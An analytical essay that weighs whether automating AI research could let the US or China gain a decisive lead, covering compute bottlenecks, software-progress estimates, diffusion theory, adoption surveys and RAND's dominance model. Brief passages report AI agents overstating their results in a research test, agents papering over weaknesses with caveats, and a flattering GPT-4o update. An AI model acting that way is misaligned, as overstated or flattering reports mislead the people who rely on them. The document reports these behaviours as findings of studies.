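Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, adding more and more labour brings the speed closer to a ceiling that it can never pass:

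K × 2^(−1/ρ)

Estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to a figure of −0.4 for American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress no more than about six times as fast as today. The ceiling rises to 32 times today's speed at −0.2 and about 100 times at −0.15, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero.

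The speed limit rises in proportion to compute (K), so a country with seven times the compute would have a limit seven times as high. If compute is a severe bottleneck, a small software lead is therefore much less dangerous to a rival with more chips, and mass would still decide the contest.

Davidson thinks the figures from other industries overstate the bottleneck. The studies behind them typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to machines changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, industries find new ways to use abundant labour, and fast AI researchers might do so in weeks.

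Davidson's best argument is that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Sceptics answer that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer experiments of that size each year, yet software progress did not slow down.

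Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers thought a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40 per cent. If they are right, seven times as much compute would make research about 1.5 times as fast, rather than the 2.6 times that Parrack's estimate implies.

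Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and zero, in which case the bottleneck would have little effect early in an explosion and a large effect later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could, in under a year, be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### What has driven software progress so far?

Sceptics can also argue from the history of AI software. In a review of the evidence, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, compared with the threefold reduction that many earlier forecasts used. The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

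GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold improvement each year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Much of the gain probably came from better training data. Developers now filter out poor text, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Distillation has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with about three per cent of the training compute.

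Other improvements help mainly in large training runs. One group of researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. In a run of 10¹⁵ calculations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and in a run 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continued to 10²³ calculations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of that gain would come from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

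In this account, software seemed to improve every year partly because developers kept applying the same few inventions to larger training runs. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could not do this, so they would need inventions that work well without more compute, and these may be rare. However, the study's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation to runs 100,000 times larger.

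These findings move the forecast in opposite directions. Faster software progress for the same research effort means a higher r, but if bigger training runs produced much of that progress, research contributed less to it. The Epoch AI review rates an explosion less likely than its author previously did, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year at about 15 per cent. This is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent, so the two sides disagree less about the likelihood than their arguments suggest.

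### How much AI research could AI do in 2026?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than one per cent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The effect on speed was smaller. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Amdahl's law shows why the speed-up might be modest. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would be only 1.35 times as fast. This is not a strict limit, because AI can also help people with the remaining tasks, but large gains in speed require AI to take over nearly all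 of the work.

AI has improved at judgement as well as coding. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgement separately from programming, using eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile requests. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same AI coding agent always wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total. The researchers gave each problem to at least two of 24 human experts under the same conditions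 and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

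Newer models reached a good answer much sooner, but their final scores, relative to the experts' scores, kept doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. The problems also had clear scores and quick feedback, which much AI research lacks. The 2.3-fold advantage saves time on one chip, which is not the same as having more chips, because running twice as many experiments at once leaves less chance to learn from each result.

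AI did much worse when it had to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the solution. Both ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 two per cent. Both overstated their results.

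This was a hard standard, because the human method had worked well enough to publish, and most researchers' ideas fail. The test also covered only one invention. Still, an explosion would need AI to produce such methods regularly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader task. AI agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers, and six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help and wrote papers on their results. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A second model, working with different supporting software, failed in similar ways.

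The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. According to the team's own account, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When an AI reviewer pointed out a weakness, they usually added a warning to the paper instead of fixing the problem.

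Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several leading members of the team were already known sceptics of rapid AI progress, though the team included colleagues who disagreed. The agents' failures still fit the results of the other tests, since AI does well when a program can score each attempt but poorly when it has to decide whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

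AI may therefore speed up some kinds of progress well before others. A program can easily measure whether a change reduces the compute a model needs to run, so automated research could soon let the same chips run many more copies. The search for new training methods would take longer to speed up. The leader would then gain mass, as more running copies, before it gained a much better model.

### Two rivals six months apart

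Suppose the leader's AI can do all AI research from month 0, and the follower's can from month 6. Before automation, software performance doubles every three months, the recent pace that Forethought assumes. After automation, the first doubling takes one month, as in Eth and Davidson's example.

If research speed grows with the square root of compute, which is close to Parrack's estimate, a follower with four times the leader's compute progresses twice as fast from the same starting point. In the accelerating case, r is 1.2, and progress stops once software has improved about a millionfold, the lowest limit in Forethought's range.

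| Progress after month 0 | Leader's software advantage at month 6 | Follower with equal compute | Follower with four times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 4 times | Stays 4 times behind | Catches up at month 12 |
| Faster but steady | 64 times | Stays 64 times behind | Catches up at month 12 |
| Faster, then fading (r = 0.7) | About 14 times | About 3 times behind at month 12, then slowly closer | Catches up at month 12 |
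| Accelerating (r = 1.2) | About 590 times | Catches up at month 14, at the limit | Catches up at month 10, at the limit |

Automation can turn a small lead into a large one even if the pace of progress then stays constant. In the steady case, the follower remains six months behind, but doublings now come three times as often, so its software is 64 times worse than the leader's instead of four times. The gap is larger in the accelerating case, which ignores duplicated work among the AI researchers. With Forethought's allowance for duplication, the leader would be about 100 times ahead at month 6 instead of 590.

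A software advantage of this size could outweigh a large advantage in chips. Eth and Davidson define a doubling of software as an improvement worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. A follower with seven times as many chips as the leader, and software that is 64 times worse, would therefore have about a ninth of the leader's research labour. But it would have seven times as many chips for experiments, so it could progress faster than the leader if compute is a tight bottleneck.

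In the accelerating case, the leader reaches the limit of its software after a little over eight months, when it is about 190,000 times ahead of a follower with equal compute. The follower keeps improving and catches up six months later. If the limit is further away, the lead grows larger and lasts longer, but the follower still reaches the limit six months after the leader, unless the leader uses its advantage to stop it.

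A follower with more compute catches up sooner. In every case without a limit, it does in six months what took the leader 12. But the United States currently leads in both software and compute, so China would be following with less compute. With a seventh as much, it would progress about 2.6 times more slowly from the same starting point. In the steady case, the American advantage would grow from 64 times at month 6 to about 850 times at month 12.

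The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. That could well be true after automation, because a company with automated researchers would have good reason to keep them inside its own data centres, where rivals could not train models on their answers. Theft would then become far more valuable. A rival that stole the leader's models and research programs at month 6 would close a 64-fold software gap in a day, and could immediately start improving the stolen software on its own chips.

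## Does wide deployment matter more than having the best model?

Faster AI research could put one country's software far ahead of another's, but software makes a country richer only when people use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power has shifted towards the countries that used a new technology most widely, even when others had invented it or made the best version. His argument fits AI fairly well so far, because only a quarter of American businesses use it and workers spend about six per cent of their hours using it. The argument would be weaker if AI systems could do the slow work of integrating themselves into factories and offices.

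### Ding's argument from history

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, Ding defines diffusion as the spread of a technology across a population of users, and for AI that population could include every sector of the economy. Many earlier writers thought a country rose by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and earning high profits from them.

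Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), an interview with Ding, gives the example of British iron. In the late 18th century, British ironmakers learned to make wrought iron cheaply by a process called puddling. Iron goods were only a small share of exports, and puddling did little for economic growth until about 1815. By then it had led to precise metalworking, and other industries had begun to use iron machinery. The case shows how slowly the benefits came, but not whether invention or adoption mattered more, because Britain both invented the process and used it widely.

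Between 1870 and 1914, different countries led in advanced technology and in its wide deployment. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and built very sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal. But American factories adopted machine tools across many more industries and used them to make standard, interchangeable parts. The United States became the world's leading economy, and its factories later used the same methods to build tanks and aircraft in huge numbers.

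*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, also discusses Japan. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan fell behind.

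Ding explains these differences mainly by the supply of ordinary engineers. A few star inventors could not have fitted machine tools into thousands of factories. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers in the late 19th century. Germany trained many, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught practical subjects. By Ding's count, the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers.

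### What Ding expects for the United States and China

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because its companies already use more software and have closer links with universities. China does well on patents, scientific papers and research spending, but less well at getting new technology into ordinary use. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit".

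In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, but in 1969 the CIA concluded that the average technology in every major branch of Soviet industry was behind that of the United States or Western Europe. Concentrating on a few standard designs had worked for Soviet tanks but worked much less well for modernising thousands of different factories, farms and offices.

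Ding thinks both governments put too much effort into being first. In 2022 Ding suggested vouchers that would let small firms buy help from universities and leading companies. In 2025 Ding criticised Washington for focusing on preventing technology leaks to China, and argued that it should keep admitting Chinese students because they add to America's supply of AI engineers. This criticism applies less well to export controls on chips, because a chip shortage limits both how widely China can use AI and how good its best model is.

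Mazarr and Agachi (2025) share Ding's emphasis on use. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for RAND, they expect AI to add to national power as people apply it to thousands of tasks in business, government and the armed forces, and they think this may take longer than some enthusiasts claim.

### Objections to the theory

David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has. Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of America's, while China's economy is still about 65 per cent as large as America's.

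China in the 1930s had a larger economy than Japan but was too poor to equip its armies, which supports Ding's argument. But China is now the world's largest manufacturer. Even if AI spreads less evenly there than in the United States, more factories could end up using it in China, so size probably deserves more weight than Ding gives it.

Daniel Drezner raises two problems of timing. Governments have to choose which general-purpose technologies to support before historians can identify them, and the gains may arrive decades later. Ding answers that researchers can identify such technologies early by counting how many kinds of patent mention them. For AI, the delay is a bigger problem than identification, since companies in almost every industry already use AI. In 2022 Ding suggested that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity if it followed earlier technologies. Counting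 from the advances of the 2010s, the effect would come in the 2050s, too late for a government worried about the 2030s.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. They don't answer the question, but it is the most serious one for Ding's theory. Unlike an electric motor, which could not rewire a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, test that software and teach the staff to use it. These tasks are much of what Ding's ordinary engineers do.

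Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people around the world for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among those whose organisations regularly used AI, 32 per cent said their organisation had already decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents.

If AI agents did most of the installation, the country with the best model could also deploy AI fastest. But a follower would get the same help once its own models were good enough, and Chinese models trail by months, while earlier technologies took decades to spread. Agents would therefore speed up deployment in both countries, and the leader would gain a lasting advantage only if it could get far enough ahead in those few months.

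The theory also covers only one kind of power. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that it concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power even when only one government had it. Likewise, an intelligence agency with a model that could break into any network would gain a great deal even if no business in the country used AI.

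### How widely Americans use AI

Estimates of AI use from American surveys range from 16 to 78 per cent because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest result. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census results with a survey of executives and one of individuals. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) has newer results from that survey of individuals. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) report research by the polling company Gallup.

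| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Published December 2026 | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| Workforce at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | May 2026 | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
| Employees who use AI daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% | Kemp |
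| Working hours spent using generative AI | May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |

Wording alone can greatly change the results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it began asking about AI used in any business function, the share of manufacturers that said yes rose from just under five per cent to about 12 per cent.

Allen attributes most of the difference between the surveys of businesses and executives to company size. About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, but more than half of the workforce is at the 0.9 per cent of firms with at least 250. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring, compared with less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer.

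But size can explain only part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from around the end of 2025, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees. That is still far below the executives' 78 per cent. Executives may count trivial uses that Census respondents leave out, or may want their companies to look modern.

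The same study found that 57 per cent of firms that use AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the Census Bureau asks about.

Hours of use are the best guide to economic effect. If u is the share of working hours that people spend using AI, and s is the number of hours they save for each hour of use, the share of all working time saved is:

u × s

In May 2026, workers used AI for 6.3 per cent of their working hours and saved 2.2 per cent of their total working time, which is about 21 minutes for every hour of use. A better model raises the time saved per hour of use, and wider deployment raises the share of hours in which AI is used. If one country's model saved twice as much time per hour of use as today's, but its workers still used AI for 6.3 per cent of their hours, it would save 4.4 per cent of working time. A rival that kept today's model but used it for 15 per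 cent of working hours would save 5.2 per cent.

The low use of AI today favours wide deployment, but better models also increase use because people find more uses for them. Quality also has more room to grow than use, which cannot exceed 100 per cent of working hours. An agent could save a day's work in return for five minutes of instructions.

### China's AI Plus policy

Chinese officials report much higher adoption. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the country's planning agency says that the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries has passed 80 per cent. Xinhua does not define the term, which could mean that four firms in five use AI somewhere, or that most large plants have at least one system. The figure also leaves out every industry that officials do not consider key, so it is not comparable with America's 25 per cent. Victor Seow,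 a historian who reviewed Ding's book, points out that observers at a distance often overstate how complete large technical systems are.

Figures for consumers are more comparable. In November 2025, about half of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work, according to Allen. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users in June 2025, or about 36 per cent of the population. The Chinese percentage is a share of everyone, including children and old people, who probably use AI less, so the real difference may be small.

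The Chinese government has a detailed policy for spreading AI, AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, set its main targets in August 2025: AI agents and AI-equipped devices should reach more than 70 per cent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials said in November 2026 that they would deepen the policy in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). They have published separate plans for manufacturing, transport, recycling and other sectors, and are giving priority to dangerous work such as mining and disaster response.

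China has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies test AI in real workplaces and turn successful projects into standards for others to copy. One of them, in the eastern city of Jinan, develops AI for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects. If every base did the same, China would have about 600 demonstrations, but it has about half a million industrial firms of significant size. The policy's success therefore depends on how many other firms copy the demonstrations.

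Progress seems to be at an early stage. Zhu Keli, a Chinese economist quoted by Xinhua, says many projects before 2026 never got past the demonstration stage. Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and warns schools and hospitals against rushing. Such an early stage is hard to reconcile with a penetration rate above 80 per cent, unless most use is very light.

Ding has warned that governments can lock a country into outdated technology by imposing standards early, because officials know too little about the technology. Pilot bases reduce this danger by testing projects before writing the standards. Local governments also make their own plans, so a mistake in one city need not spread to the others.

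Officials often cite the size of the AI industry as a sign of progress. *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (杨, 2026) puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, with over 6,200 companies. The yuan figure measures how much AI companies sell, the kind of measure Ding thinks misled earlier observers of Germany and Japan.

The best evidence that China leads in deployment comes from its factories. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. But China has more than 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States fewer than 13 million, so the two countries installed robots at about the same rate per worker. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and do not run advanced AI, though better AI could later control them.

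In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts argues that Chinese companies have concentrated on cheap, practical AI while American ones have pursued larger models. He suggests that small gains across many firms could add up to a large productivity gap before Americans noticed, but gives no figures for these gains. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the Sinica podcast asks Ding whether open-source AI could help China close its diffusion deficit. Open-source AI could remove one obstacle, since a small factory can use a published model without paying its developer, but the factory would still need somebody to install it.

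### From a capable model to useful output

Much of AI's benefit to individual workers does not show up in their employers' profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of AI users said it made them more productive, but 37 per cent of respondents said it had increased their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the gains.

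Many American factories first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor, but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The largest gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Similarly, Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies with the largest gains from AI had also redesigned how people worked, although well-managed companies might have done better anyway. Kemp found that frequent AI users spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how they worked with colleagues.

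A model also needs a company's own data. It cannot schedule deliveries without knowing what is in the warehouse, and many firms keep such records in old systems that do not work together. In late August 1944, American tanks in France stopped for lack of fuel because the army had too few trucks to bring it forward from Normandy, where there was plenty. A firm can likewise pay for an excellent model and get little from it because the model never receives the information it needs.

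Trust affects how much time AI saves. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, while instructing an AI system takes 5 minutes and checking its answer takes 20. The worker saves 35 minutes if the answer is right. If one answer in ten is wrong and the worker has to redo those tasks by hand, the average saving falls to 29 minutes. If checking takes a full hour, using AI wastes time even when it is always right. A more reliable model helps most when the firm trusts it enough to check only a sample of its work.

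Machinery is the slowest part of deployment, because factories have to build each robot, as they did each tank, and buyers then have to install it. China's industrial capacity gives it a large advantage in this part.

An installed AI system needs upkeep because suppliers change their file formats, companies replace their software, and a new version of a model may handle old instructions differently. Seow stresses upkeep in a review that retells a Russian story. In the story, a craftsman tries to warn the tsar that soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust. A shortage of repair supplies did similar harm to the Panther tanks at Kursk.

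The war also directly illustrates Ding's argument about ordinary skills. In 1940 the United States had about 27 million cars, or one for every five people, so the army could recruit many men who already knew how to drive and repair vehicles. Germany had built some of the world's best cars, but far fewer Germans owned one, and its army still depended heavily on horses.

### Does heavy use improve the next model?

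AI developers can learn from millions of conversations a day, so wide deployment could in principle improve the quality of their models as well.

The clearest early evidence is from 2022, when OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on customers' requests, with example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training needed only tens of thousands of requests, which a company with a million users can collect as easily as one with a billion.

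More data helps when users show clearly whether an answer was good. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, trained its model on whether programmers accepted or rejected the program's suggestions. In 2025 the company reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that programmers were 28 per cent more likely to accept each one. Ratings from ordinary users are less reliable. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o, which became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

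DeepSeek had few users when it built R1, which is good evidence that a developer does not need many users. Most leading companies also promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, so they often cannot train on records of the most valuable work.

Robots may be an exception, because the internet contains far less data about handling objects than about writing or programming. A country with more factories could collect more of this data, which would favour China. Whether this produces better robots depends on how many factories record useful data and share it, and there is little public evidence about either.

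Revenue links use to quality more dependably, because customers' payments help buy the chips for the next model. RAND researchers have described this kind of feedback in equations. But users' payments now cover only part of the cost. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and much of that money comes from investors, loans and the profits of older businesses such as advertising. If investors lost confidence, revenue from use would matter much more. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said that running costs had already limited their use of AI.

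Chinese developers that publish their weights give up part of this benefit. When an American cloud company runs a downloaded Chinese model for its customers, the developer usually receives neither payment nor data. It gains a better reputation, and outside programmers may improve its model for free, but rivals can use those improvements too.

Firms and workers also learn from using AI, and a foreign rival cannot download their experience. About half of the AI users in McKinsey's survey said AI had helped them develop new skills. That experience has not yet shown up in company results. In both 2025 and 2026, about six per cent of respondents attributed at least five per cent of their organisation's operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

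## When would a narrow technical lead be decisive?

Spreading AI through an economy takes years, while the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. A lead that short can settle the rivalry only if the leader does something irreversible before the rival catches up, or if the lead grows by itself. People who expect a decisive lead usually imagine a military breakthrough or an economy that pulls further ahead every year. Both are possible, but a lead of months would be enough for either only if AI sped up military research or economic growth far more than it has so far.

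### Strategic and economic advantage

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The United States did not meet this standard even when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating so large a country.

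In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) describes how a lead could also be decisive economically. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in AI makes it richer, its wealth increases the lead, and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. A modest lead could grow into such an advantage over many years. The leading country could then afford to dominate others, but its government would still have to choose to do so and overcome resistance.

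### The case for a lead of months

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI could produce a decisive military lead. He expects AI to take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. He argues that billions of copies could then do a century of military research on weapons, sensors and cyber attacks in less than ten years.

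Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

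He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. The arithmetic supports the upper end of that range. If AI makes military research ten times as fast, a lead of two and a half years equals 25 years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead equals only five years, which matters much less to armed forces that keep aircraft in service for 40 years. Research would have to go 50 times as fast for a six-month lead to equal 25 years.

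Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves very quickly, because the leader might have superhuman AI while its rival's was still about as good as a person. The leader could then disable the rival's forces by hacking them, before building any new weapons. This would avoid the delays of research and production, but the leader would have to find usable flaws in nearly all of the rival's important military systems at once.

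The Gulf War is a weaker precedent for a decisive technical lead than its casualty figures make it seem. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The United States had also spent years building modern Abrams tanks and training crews to use them. It sent more than 1,800, so the coalition had its better technology in large quantities from the first day. A country whose AI had just designed a better tank would still have to build the tanks and train the crews.

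### Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to slow down so that safety research can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and cited US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in support, whose view Seth (2026) had reported in June in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

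Amodei's first reason was that Chinese projects would take risks with AI that might escape human control. His second was that if they avoided those dangers, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He did not explain in the essay how better models would let China do this.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects a government that controls a new AI capability, such as coordinating drone swarms, to deploy it within weeks. It also expects better AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which would extend a lead in AI to other technologies. If a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable model.

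Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. These policies would also help the company against its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic describes the rivalry as a contest with no finish line, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using AI faster and selling it more widely.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need competitive AI but objects that Amodei asserts without showing that a lead would bring domination. A country can lead in hacking, robotics, factory automation or mathematics, and different countries may lead in each. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale and will survive the next model release. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers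 and trained units, which a better model does not provide.

Jeffrey Ding, who argues that wide use matters more than invention, made a similar complaint in his ChinAI newsletter, where *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence about China to religious dogma. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), and a senior Chinese security official accused the United States, without naming it, of using its lead to hold back other countries.

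Bauschard is right to criticize the essay over factories, but the objection also gives Amodei a better argument. China already makes most of the world's small drones. If it also had the best AI, it could put that AI into far more weapons than the United States could. The same lead in models would therefore be more useful militarily to China than to the United States, at least in drone warfare near the Chinese coast.

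### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma set out to find when an early lead fades and when it feeds itself. The model follows a leader and a follower and three gaps between them:

- Δx, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- Δz, the deployment gap, is how much more AI work the leader's economy uses per person.
- Δh, the hardware gap, is how much more computing capacity the leader has for running AI.

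Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much. Three equations give the speed at which the gaps change each year:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(0, Δz − Δh)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The first terms, φ, ξ and ψ, represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the follower catches up by copying and investing. At λx = −0.14, for instance, the technology gap halves about every five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can learn from it.

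The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns from using AI at a rate β, but only from AI it has the hardware to run, so the first equation takes the smaller of Δz and Δh. Better technology increases deployment at a rate ρ. If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the shortage of hardware holds deployment back with strength τ. The leader also spends part of its extra income, Δy, on more hardware at a rate μ.

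In this model AI can do any job a person can do, so the number of workers no longer limits output. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δz when hardware is plentiful and Δx + Δh when it is scarce. Slower investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot by itself stop growth driven by technology and deployment.

### When the gap feeds itself

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and the follower is good at catching up, so that λx and λz are both negative. A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, because at that size the follower's catching up cancels what the leader learns from use. A technology gap of that size can in turn sustain a deployment gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this is larger than the original gap of 1, the advantage grows each time round the loop. The condition is therefore:

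βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, the leader can run only as much AI as its hardware allows. The loop then goes from income to hardware, from hardware to learning, and from better technology back to income. The gaps grow if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma gives example values for four possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress slows and followers catch up quickly. In the "stable gap", they catch up at a medium pace. In the "development flywheel", followers copy quickly but leaders learn a great deal from use. In the "intelligence explosion", better AI speeds up its own improvement. The table puts these values into both conditions.

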